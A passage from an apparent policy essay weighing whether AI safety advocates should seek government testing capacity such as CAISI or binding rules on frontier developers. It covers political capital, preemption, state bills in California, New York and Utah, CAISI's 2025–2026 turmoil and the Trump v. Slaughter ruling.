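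His reply is convincing about delay but less so about which measure to ask for, because advocates can also practise on a bill to create an office. Green-Lowe acknowledged that beginners might start with less controversial policies or with state and local politics. The Center for AI Policy's own approach was mainly to draft a bill and familiarise legislators with it before a crisis. That takes far fewer resources than a full campaign, and a group could do it while lobbying for an office.

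### Whether a weak measure crowds out a strong one

Advocates of binding rules worry that offices without authority give legislators and companies an excuse not to do more. A legislator can tell voters that the government is testing AI, and a company can tell legislators that it is cooperating. According to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026), critics of the June order similarly feared that it would offer reassurance for show while changing very little about how and when companies release models.

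Green-Lowe had a related complaint about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. He thought its direct benefit was small, since a company could report that a model seemed risky and then release it anyway. He also thought that acting without Congress made it harder to pass the further laws needed, because only one party supported the order. His concern here was that a weak measure would create opposition to stronger ones, rather than complacency. Others in the same debate thought the order had helped by drawing attention to safety testing.

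It is hard to find evidence that weak measures displace strong ones. The most useful comparison comes from Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, a Federation of American Scientists article about two voluntary schemes that could have become binding:

| | NIST Cybersecurity Framework | Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary start | Published in 2014 after an executive order | Published by the Obama administration in 2012 |
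| Attempt to bind | A 2017 order made federal agencies adopt it | A 2015 draft bill would have let a regulator enforce it |
| Result | Binding on agencies and, through contracts, on many suppliers; still voluntary for most private infrastructure | No sponsor in Congress, and never introduced |

Liu attributes the difference to leverage. The White House could put pressure on agencies through their budgets and on contractors through purchasing, but it had no such leverage over companies like Facebook. In Liu's account, the privacy bill failed because industry thought it too strict and consumer groups thought it too weak. Neither case shows legislators rejecting a law because a voluntary scheme already existed. But the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for most private companies after twelve years, so supporters of rules can reasonably doubt that time alone turns guidance into law.

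Aviation is a more encouraging precedent. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, airline safety rules grew out of company practices and voluntary standards that governments gradually wrote into law. But this took decades, and an advocate who thinks dangerous AI is a few years away can't wait that long.

Reactions to the June order are some evidence against displacement. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed it and asked Congress to pass his own bill for mandatory evaluations. Several safety groups responded in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) called it an important step and asked for a mandatory review that could block a release. They all treated the voluntary scheme as the starting point for a stronger demand. But they already wanted binding rules, and the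 concern is the effect on undecided legislators. An undecided member who voted against mandatory review because the voluntary kind existed would be much better evidence for displacement.

The order's history isn't evidence of displacement either. Mandatory review was dropped from the discussions before Trump signed, and he had publicly objected to anything that might slow American companies. Without the voluntary version, there would probably have been no order. Until better evidence appears, fear of displacement is a weak reason for advocates to refuse an office, though it is a better reason to say publicly, when they accept one, that more is needed.

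### Knowing enough to write a rule

Green-Lowe argued that a useful rule can be simple even under uncertainty. He proposed that before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars, a developer should have to check with somebody else, such as an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an internal safety researcher legally protected from dismissal. In his view, some regulation is warranted whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2047. An earlier Lawfare article similarly acknowledged significant uncertainty but considered dangerous abilities likely enough in the next generation of models to justify targeted regulation.

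He also estimated that the Center for AI Policy's bill would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion a year. He compared this with a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is valued at only $1 million. On the same figures, the bill would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly risk of such a disaster by roughly one in a million.

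Almost any rule would pass this test. A rule that raised the risk by one in a million, perhaps by handing the lead to a less careful developer, would do as much harm as a rule that lowered it by one in a million would do good. Green-Lowe asks opponents to name a specific drawback that could outweigh the benefits. Winter and Bullock offer a general one, that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. That example is a good reason to be wary of detailed rules for a particular technology, but a much weaker reason to be wary of a duty to get a second opinion.

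How much knowledge is enough therefore depends on the rule. Miotti proposed a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, around the size of ChatGPT, except inside a single international project. Below that cap, companies building fairly large models would have to prove them safe first. But he also argued that nobody has a complete list of dangerous abilities or reliable tests for them. If so, a company couldn't prove its model safe, and the requirement would work as a ban. Miotti might accept that result, since he thinks developers should bear the burden of proof. But a legislator who votes for a safety test should know whether anyone can pass it. Justifying Green-Lowe's second opinion takes much less knowledge.

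### The SB 1047 threshold

Even a modest rule has to specify whom it covers. The standard warning about this is Winter and Bullock's example of SB 1047. DeepSeek's cheaper model would have made the bill's $100 million cutoff obsolete within months, and changing the cutoff would have required a new bill.

The comparison is a little rough, because DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for the final training run leaves out earlier experiments and later work on the base model. The cutoff would still have covered every model that cost more than $100 million, but it would have missed a cheap model with similar abilities.

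Green-Lowe's general reply to such cases is that a law that will become outdated still protects people until then. A safety law that prevents an engineered pandemic in 2028 is worth passing even if it is useless by 2032. Waiting makes sense only if later drafters will find the problem easier, or if the outdated law does more harm than good. He doubts that later drafters will have it easier, because he expects AI to change faster. That seems right, but supporters of rules who worry about displacement should also worry that rules can cause it. Legislators could point to an outdated rule as proof that they had dealt with AI, just as they could point to a weak office.

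The better reply is Winter and Bullock's own remedy, a threshold that a regulator can update. They note that earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to change and no cost cutoff. The drafters seem to have given up that flexibility to gain support, probably adding the fixed number to reassure startups that the bill would affect only very large businesses.

A flexible threshold also needs an office to track what models can do and what they cost, write the new definition and defend it in court. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court has been limiting how much Congress can delegate to agencies. Even with such an office, the legislature has to choose the right basic category. The EU AI Office has wide discretion over which models pose systemic risk, but the EU AI Act applies the systemic-risk duties to models rather than companies, so it is often unclear when a modified model counts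 as a new one.

Green-Lowe's side had already planned for most of this. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have created an Office of Standards whose only job was to keep up with AI and rewrite the technical thresholds. The bill would also have let citizens ask the agency to act on new threats and required the agency to respond. A campaign for that bill would have had to win both a binding rule and the staff and budget for an office.

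## Whether capacity costs less political capital than rules

Since the Center for AI Policy's bill needed both a rule and an office, its lobbyists had reason to ask which half was the harder sell. Supporters of building capacity first generally assume that it is the rule. The answer depends on what legislators are being asked to do, because a measure can cost political capital at three points:

1. Endorsement, such as a speech, a cosponsorship or a favorable committee vote.
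2. Enactment, which takes both chambers and the signature of a president or governor.
3. Money, which an office needs every year.

In Congress, capacity is clearly easier to endorse than binding rules. The evidence that it is easier to enact is much weaker, and the need for yearly funding falls mostly on capacity.

### Getting endorsements

The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the bill to codify CAISI, in June 2026. Members of both parties said it authorized too little money. Roll Call reported that Chairman Brian Babin, a Republican, supported authorizing more than $20 million a year. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have voted for Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million.

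Mandatory testing has received less support. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a system without doing so. Congress has so far treated it as a messaging bill, which states a position but which few people expect to pass.

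Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is much more ambitious than H.R. 9363, though, which may explain part of the difference. Obernolte and Trahan offer a closer comparison because they have worked on both kinds of measure. After their draft of the Great American AI Act stalled, they put its main duties into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which would require risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports from the largest developers. The bill had five original cosponsors in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and 11 from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. That is decent support for a binding rule, but by then the office already had the support of a whole committee.

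State legislators have endorsed rules more readily. California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, when the bill still had its strictest duties. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate.

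Neither SB 1047 nor HB 286 became law. Legislators risk little in a lopsided early vote, since opponents can still stop the measure later. The unanimous vote for H.R. 9363 therefore shows that almost nobody on the committee minded CAISI, but not that Congress will spend floor time on it.

### Getting a law enacted

In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both bills would have written the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, into law. Industry and safety groups jointly urged Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year, but neither bill reached a floor vote, and both expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

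H.R. 9363 could easily go the same way. Any bill that has not reached the president by the end of December has to start again in the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). S. 3952, the Senate bill to codify CAISI, faces the same deadline. When members returned from Thanksgiving, they had three working weeks left and needed part of them to keep the government open after 11 December.

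Small bills often pass as attachments to a larger bill that Congress feels it must pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense policy bill. But Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some key lawmakers feared the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades. They were divided over the war in Iran and over total spending of more than $1 trillion. Negotiators were considering attaching the defense bill to the stopgap funding bill, but some appropriations leaders opposed this.

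A provision codifying CAISI would also compete with other measures for a place in the defense bill. Lau and colleagues describe a push to add limits on AI chip exports to China, which gained momentum and had the support of both the Republican speaker and the House Democratic leader. An advocate who could ask the negotiators for only one favor might have had to choose between codifying CAISI and tightening chip controls.

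Binding rules have done no better in Congress, which has yet to pass a safety duty for frontier developers. But states have enacted several. California and New York have laws on published frameworks, and Illinois has an audit law. The count of enacted laws is therefore evidence against the claim that capacity takes less political capital than rules.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is between bills in different legislatures. Congress passes few laws of any kind, and the president opposes binding rules. But advocates can choose where to work, and a legal duty in California or New York has so far been easier to get than a federal statute for CAISI.

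Governments can build some capacity without going through a legislature. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute without a vote in Congress, and the British government created its own institute by executive decision. An office can take very little political capital to obtain if an advocate needs only a minister's or a president's agreement. The claim that capacity takes less political capital than rules is strongest for offices like these and weaker for offices that legislators have to write into law.

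### Getting money every year

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. Obernolte thinks it needs about $100 million. Many people agree that the office is underfunded, but its funding has not yet increased.

Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 funding bill, which directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million to expand the work through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI less. Even the full amount was only about half of one percent of NIST's $1.85 billion total.

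A higher authorization wouldn't remove this problem, because Congress could still appropriate less than it had authorized. Each spring, advocates would have to return to the appropriations committees, where CAISI competes for funding with NIST's other work and with much larger programmes.

The fiscal 2027 talks show how crowded those committees' agendas are. Bloomberg Government's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026) reports that in May the House Appropriations Committee approved its commerce, justice and science bill by 32 votes to 28, on party lines. The bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to a summary by the committee's Democrats. Members were voting on a $77 billion package, so the party split is weak evidence of their views on CAISI. But although both parties like the testing office, its funding still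 depends on a bill that only one of them supported.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own funding bills on 12 November. Its summary of the bill that covers NIST, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for the agency and doesn't mention CAISI. Negotiations between the chambers had stalled by late November, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter *The Topline* (2026). Patty Murray, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, wanted a stopgap into early 2027 so that her party could negotiate from its new majority.

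Stopgap funding bills usually continue the previous year's spending. The one that runs out on 11 December holds funding largely at fiscal 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. Under another like it, CAISI's funding would probably stay near $10 million for some months more, even if Congress wrote the center into law in December.

Some rules also need money, such as licensing schemes. But a duty such as publishing a safety framework binds developers whether or not Congress has passed a budget, and prosecutors can enforce it with existing funds. Simple rules therefore cost much less each year than offices, a difference that grows over time.

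Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office takes a group 10 units of effort to establish and 3 units a year to keep funded, while a rule takes 25 units to enact and 1 unit a year to defend. The totals are equal after seven and a half years, at 32.5 units each. The office therefore takes less effort for a group that expects the main danger within five years, and the rule takes less for a group planning over ten.

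The office loses its advantage if its advocates need several attempts. If two campaigns fail and the third succeeds, at 10 units each, they will have used 30 units of political capital before the office receives any money, more than a rule that passed the first time would have taken. CAISI's supporters already failed once, in 2024. A rule may also need several attempts, so the comparison depends on the likely number of campaigns as well as the size of each.

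### Preemption as a hidden price

Advocates can also give up something they already have in exchange for a measure. In the June discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), the concession was state law.

The draft would have given advocates a good deal:

- CAISI would have had an authorization of $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current funding.
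- It could also have charged fees to licensed auditors and large developers, and spent them without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. This would have cut the yearly price of the office.
- Large frontier developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety framework.
- Frontier developers would have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to the police or another law enforcement agency if people were in imminent danger.
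- Breaking these duties could have cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

In exchange, no state could have made or enforced a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI, and ordinary lawsuits could have continued.

The federal duties in this trade were narrower than the freeze. They covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and only developers with revenue above $50 million. The framework duty began at $500 million in revenue. The freeze covered the development of any model by anyone. A state could not have set safety rules for a smaller company training a dangerous model with less computing power, and the federal duties would not have applied either.

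The draft would also have loosened some existing duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while the draft allowed 15 days for most incidents. The draft added some requirements that California and New York lacked, including compulsory outside audits, so an advocate could reasonably have accepted it. But that would have meant accepting the whole package, and CAISI's $100 million a year was only the most visible part. One safety group thought the package did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

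State legislators also objected to the freeze. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use it in court against state measures. One signer, Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's HB 286, told a Washington panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The office and the audit scheme would also have ended after three years, so if Congress did nothing in 2029, states would have recovered their powers just as the federal system lapsed.

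How much advocates would lose by accepting a freeze depends on how secure state laws are without it. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Utah's bill failed after one letter from the White House. Advocates who count every state bill as a loss are probably overestimating what they would give up.

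They may also underestimate how much preemption is worth to the other side. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the association's economist estimated preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption. Even if the true figure is a small fraction of that, companies want preemption badly and have struggled to get it on their own. Safety advocates should therefore ask for much more than a bigger testing office in return for supporting it.

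In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved preemption into the FRONTIER Act, in a narrower form. Section 9(b) would stop states from adding new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Since H.R. 9363 contains no preemption, an advocate who wants only the office can now support it without giving up any state law, but supporting the federal rule means accepting preemption.

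Trahan may be about to remove most of it. On 19 November she released an outline of changes that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal law. That would make the FRONTIER Act a much better deal for safety advocates, but it would give companies and Republicans less reason to support it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

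### What California and New York traded

Two state bills show legislators weighing an office against a set of duties. California's bill lost its office, while New York's gained one as its duties got weaker.

| | California's SB 1047 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | A new Frontier Model Division to issue guidance and review developers' compliance certificates | No AI office; the attorney general would enforce the duties |
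| Later change to the office | Amendments in August 2024 removed the Division | An agreement with the governor in December 2025 added an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Later change to the duties | Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety | The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm went, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million |
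| Outcome | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |

SB 1047 is awkward for the view that new government offices are easier to win than rules. Anthropic and others asked for the removal of the bill's proposed Frontier Model Division, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed but kept a softened legal duty on developers. The bill also kept a board of experts and some of the Division's work, inside an existing state agency. Apparently an additional regulator was politically harder to keep than a softened duty.

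Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after legislators removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, so restoring the Division probably wouldn't have changed his mind. The amendments may have helped the bill pass the Assembly, but the outcome doesn't show whether they were needed. SB 53, the frontier AI law California enacted in 2025, sends incident reports to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services and creates no new AI regulator.

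New York's bargain fits the view that capacity is easier to win than rules. The legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025, and Governor Hochul used her veto power to obtain changes. The amended law closely followed California's. It lowered the original bill's fines, dropped its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and added a new office. Hochul could agree to the office more easily than to strict duties, since she would control the department that housed it.

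The powers that come with an office seem to explain the difference. California's Division would have reviewed certificates that developers had to sign, in a bill with strong liability for harm. New York's office was added after the toughest duty had been dropped. This is a guess from only two cases, but the political capital needed to create an office or pass a rule may depend on how much it would let the government demand of companies, rather than on which of the two it is.

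### Cheap because it binds nobody

This makes the unanimous vote for H.R. 9363 hard to interpret. Sponsors usually drop whatever would defeat a proposal before bringing it to a vote, so the offices that reach a vote mostly lack authority. Comparing that vote with the fate of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill therefore means comparing a weak office with a strong rule, which shows more about how a proposal's strength affects its chances than about whether offices are easier to pass than rules.

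This comparison has a selection problem, because the available cases were chosen for a reason connected to the result. A fair comparison would hold constant how much each measure constrains developers. Congress hasn't voted on an office that can demand documents or block a release, so nobody knows how much political capital one would take. The best available clue is the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". That bill had 11 cosponsors, and the unanimous vote was on a different bill.

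The same problem affects rules. States have enacted duties to publish a safety framework, which are among the mildest duties a legislature could choose. xAI could satisfy California's version with a bare description of its practices, so an advocate who cites that law as proof that rules can pass should expect the reply that it passed because it required little.

It is useful to ask who would lobby against any proposal. OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI. The company may value competent government testing, see a bigger CAISI as a way to avoid something stricter, or both. Whatever its reason, its support shows that the present office burdens it little, so advocates shouldn't treat that support as evidence that the office restrains it. In July 2026 Transformer noted that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies was legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

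Measures that take little political capital can still reduce risk. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, and according to Transformer, it regularly finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies miss. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies fixed or at least disclosed problems because a well-staffed office had looked for them. The political capital a measure takes is therefore a poor guide to its value, and advocates need separate evidence of what an office does once it exists.

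Funding also meets political resistance, even when it puts no constraint on companies, once advocates seek enough of it to matter. Obernolte's $100 million amendment would have added no duties and given officials no new authority over developers, yet the bill stayed at $20 million. Selection can't explain that, because a larger office of the same kind would have bound nobody either.

### Whether rules became cheaper in late 2026

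Three events in the second half of 2026 could have reduced the political capital needed to pass binding rules. AI agents attacked real companies, the head of a leading developer called for compulsory testing, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

Senator Maria Cantwell's change of position is the clearest sign of movement toward mandatory rules. Earlier in the year she cosponsored S. 3952, which would codify CAISI and have it develop voluntary testing standards. On 7 October she published a framework under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would test those models continuously. Developers would have to report safety incidents and pass independent audits. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she has left enforcement for later negotiation, though an aide said it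 could include civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell will chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, which will give her control of the agenda for mandatory rules.

Others have moved in the same direction. Two Democrats and a Republican lead a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting and government authority to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Republican Ted Cruz, the Senate Commerce Committee's outgoing chairman, said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, although he also wants a federal standard to deal with differing state laws.

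The election result is harder to interpret. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll doesn't show how many voters were worried about losing control of AI and how many about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring, so the second group was probably large. Legislators may respond to that group with rules on power and water use that do nothing about dangerous models.

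Endorsing rules therefore takes less political capital than it did, and getting a committee vote on one probably does too. The political capital needed to enact rules has fallen much less, because the new majorities are short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act may satisfy more Democrats but lose its main Republican sponsor, which is a bad trade if the bill needs Trump's signature.

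The elections also made capacity easier to win. Rosa DeLauro, who is likely to return as chair of the House Appropriations Committee, opposed cuts to science agencies and wants a stopgap only until February, so that her party can set the final funding levels. Lofgren and Obernolte both favor a much larger CAISI, so its $10 million could finally grow. But DeLauro named education, housing and energy as her priorities, and the disputes over the war in Iran come before all of them. If rules and capacity have both become easier to win, an advocate with limited time has no new reason to switch from one to the other.

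State politics may have changed more than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. They also won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and attorneys general enforce many of these laws. In Utah, Fiefia beat an incumbent in the Republican primary, won a state Senate seat and plans to reintroduce his bill. The president cannot veto state laws, but the White House has shown that it can stop a Republican legislature from passing one.

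That raises the value of what preemption would take away. In June 2026, an advocate who traded three years of state lawmaking for a well-funded CAISI would have given up the chance of laws in a few states. The same trade in 2027 would give up that chance in several more states, so anyone willing to make it should ask for more in return.

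## Whether an office is easier to weaken than a rule

A common argument for binding rules is that they survive changes of government better than offices do, because a president can weaken an office without going through Congress, while a law binds companies until a legislature changes it. Offices do seem easier to weaken quietly. But governments have also delayed, ignored and repealed rules on technology, and a repealed rule can be harder to restore than a neglected office.

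### How an office can decline with its mandate intact

In *Structural Deregulation*, the law professors Freeman and Jacobs (2021) describe how a president can stop an agency from doing its job without changing its legal mandate, which is often called hollowing out. A president can damage any of the things an agency depends on, including its staff, leadership, resources, expertise and reputation, by leaving posts empty, disregarding its experts, moving its money to other work, keeping it busy with pointless tasks or disparaging it in public. Each step may look like ordinary management, and the harm becomes clear only when the steps add up.

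Freeman and Jacobs contrast hollowing out with substantive deregulation, in which a government weakens or withdraws a particular rule. Substantive deregulation usually happens in public, affects only that rule and can be challenged in court, so the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. Hollowing out happens largely out of sight, and the next president has to spend time rebuilding.

Courts offer little help, for several reasons:

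- The Constitution tells the president to execute the laws faithfully, but it is unclear whether a court could order any remedy when he lets an agency decay.
- The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, generally doesn't apply to the president. Its rulemaking requirements also exempt agency management and personnel.
- Laws meant to protect civil servants, limit temporary appointments and stop presidents from withholding money all leave workarounds.

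Freeman and Jacobs therefore look mainly to Congress for a remedy, though they expect political obstacles there too. They consider Trump's first term the most extreme recent example, but they also cite Nixon and Reagan and warn that a president of either party could use the same methods.

An AI office created by executive decision is easier to weaken than an agency that Congress set up. When a president withholds resources from an agency that Congress set up, critics can argue that he is defying Congress. CAISI has no statute of its own, so that argument is much weaker in its case.

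A statute doesn't guarantee an office's survival either. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members expert advice on science and technology. The office cost roughly $22 million a year by 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it. It closed that September, after producing about 750 reports. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so for more than thirty years the office has remained authorized by law but has had no staff or funding. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to restart it, but the proposal never became law.

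This is the clearest case of an office closing solely for lack of money. Congress openly stopped funding its own adviser, so the case is a poor example of stealth, but it shows how hard such a decision is to reverse once the staff have gone. If the 1972 law had placed a simple duty on companies, they would still have had to obey it after 1995.

### CAISI's record since 2025

CAISI's troubles began in February 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Its first director left, and news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recently hired staff. The institute was little more than a year old, so cuts aimed at new employees threatened it more than they did older parts of the agency.

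That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change of name, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026). NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's primary point of contact. The center continued testing, although its new name suggested a change of purpose. In September it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) later cited in a letter to the administration on the need to evaluate frontier AI.

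The administration damaged CAISI further in 2026. In April it chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the office, and then replaced him. Transformer reported that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure. The Commerce Department said Burns was still onboarding when it decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic, with which it was in dispute.

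Accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started, but either way the administration could drop him without showing that he was unfit for the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was a qualified scientist, so the change is stronger evidence of political control of the post than of a loss of expertise.

In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website on CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer reported both decisions. Neither ended CAISI's testing, but outsiders could no longer tell what it had tested or found. The order to stop publishing is the clearest case of CAISI being hollowed out, because it took away part of the center's existing work without needing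 a vote.

CAISI also had little say in the government's most important decisions about frontier models that summer, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but the test results apparently had little influence. According to Transformer, the outcome came from a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks.

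This is weaker evidence of hollowing out. An office can only lose influence it already had, and CAISI had never been in charge of export controls, which belong to a different part of the Commerce Department. Even an administration with nothing against an advisory office can easily leave it out of a decision in which it has no formal role.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary", according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman took over as acting director while still running NIST, which he had led only since the end of June. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks. Around the same time, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI among the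 agencies involved, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

In August, members of Congress asked why the center's reports had stopped. By November it had a new name, CAISSI, but still no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both are possible, and it is hard for outsiders to judge which is happening because the center's results are unpublished.

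### What survived

CAISI still has considerable capacity. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under President Biden. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety. The center had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, and its regular funding had stayed at $10 million.

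The center also kept its support in Congress. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363 in the same month that the administration stopped the center from publishing. That support didn't restore the reports, but it would make closing the center more awkward for any administration.

CAISI lost stable leadership and its public voice but kept its funding and much of its expertise, at least until the summer. The description of its staff dates from before Fall resigned, and the Associated Press later mentioned departures without giving a number.

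Some of the damage would be easy to repair. The Commerce secretary could appoint a director and let the center publish again, and neither step needs a new law. But the months of silence are harder to make up for. The center was meant to inform legislation, and legislators spent the autumn debating mandatory testing without its recent findings.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

Congress used to protect some agencies from this kind of interference by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had five commissioners with seven-year terms. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

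In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC issues binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases and sues in federal court. The majority held that this is executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so he must be able to remove the people who use it. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from such firings.

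The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* has limits. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's distinct history. The *Slaughter* majority also acknowledged that some offices may have no executive power, and it did not define where that power begins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision leaves open how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior officer, and could affect job protection for ordinary civil servants.

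CAISI's director never had this protection, so the ruling doesn't change the center's day-to-day position. The administration dropped Burns two months before the Court decided the case.

The effect on future proposals is much larger. Advocates can no longer expect a federal AI regulator that issues licences or fines to be independent of the president. Even if its leaders were commissioners from both parties with long terms, the president could still fire them.

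An office that only tests models and publishes results might have a better claim to independence than one with power over developers, because it would compel nobody. But CAISI sits inside the Commerce Department, and the Court described the old exception as covering only bodies with "no place in the executive department". Congress would probably have to move CAISI out of the department first, and a court might still reject the claim.

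*Slaughter* weakens some binding rules too, because many federal duties depend on an agency like the FTC to enforce them. A president who dislikes a duty can now replace the commissioners who would bring the cases. He cannot replace state attorneys general, so a similar duty under California or New York law is better protected from him.

The ruling also makes it riskier to give a federal agency wide powers. Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that if Congress later tried to take back some of an agency's powers, the president would probably veto the bill. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. Advocates who ask for a strong regulator should consider both whether a hostile president would neglect it and how he might use it.

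### How governments weaken rules

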